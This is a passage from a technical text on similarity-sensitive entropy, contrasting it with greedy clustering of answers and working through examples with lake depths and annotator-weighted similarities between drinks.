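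Similarity-sensitive entropy can use such judgements without grouping the answers into classes. For the three lake depths of 100, 105 and 110 metres, greedy clustering gave 0 or 0.64 nats depending on the order of the answers. If the three depths are equally frequent and each matching pair has a similarity of 1, H(Z) is 0.27 nats in any order. A researcher could also set each similarity to the share of annotators who consider the two answers equivalent. If four out of five annotators consider green and black tea equivalent, the similarity is 0.8 and the entropy of the ten drinks is 0.74 nats. No annotator's own judgements would give that value, since four would give 0.69 nats and the fifth 1.03, so a study should report the individual values beside the pooled one.
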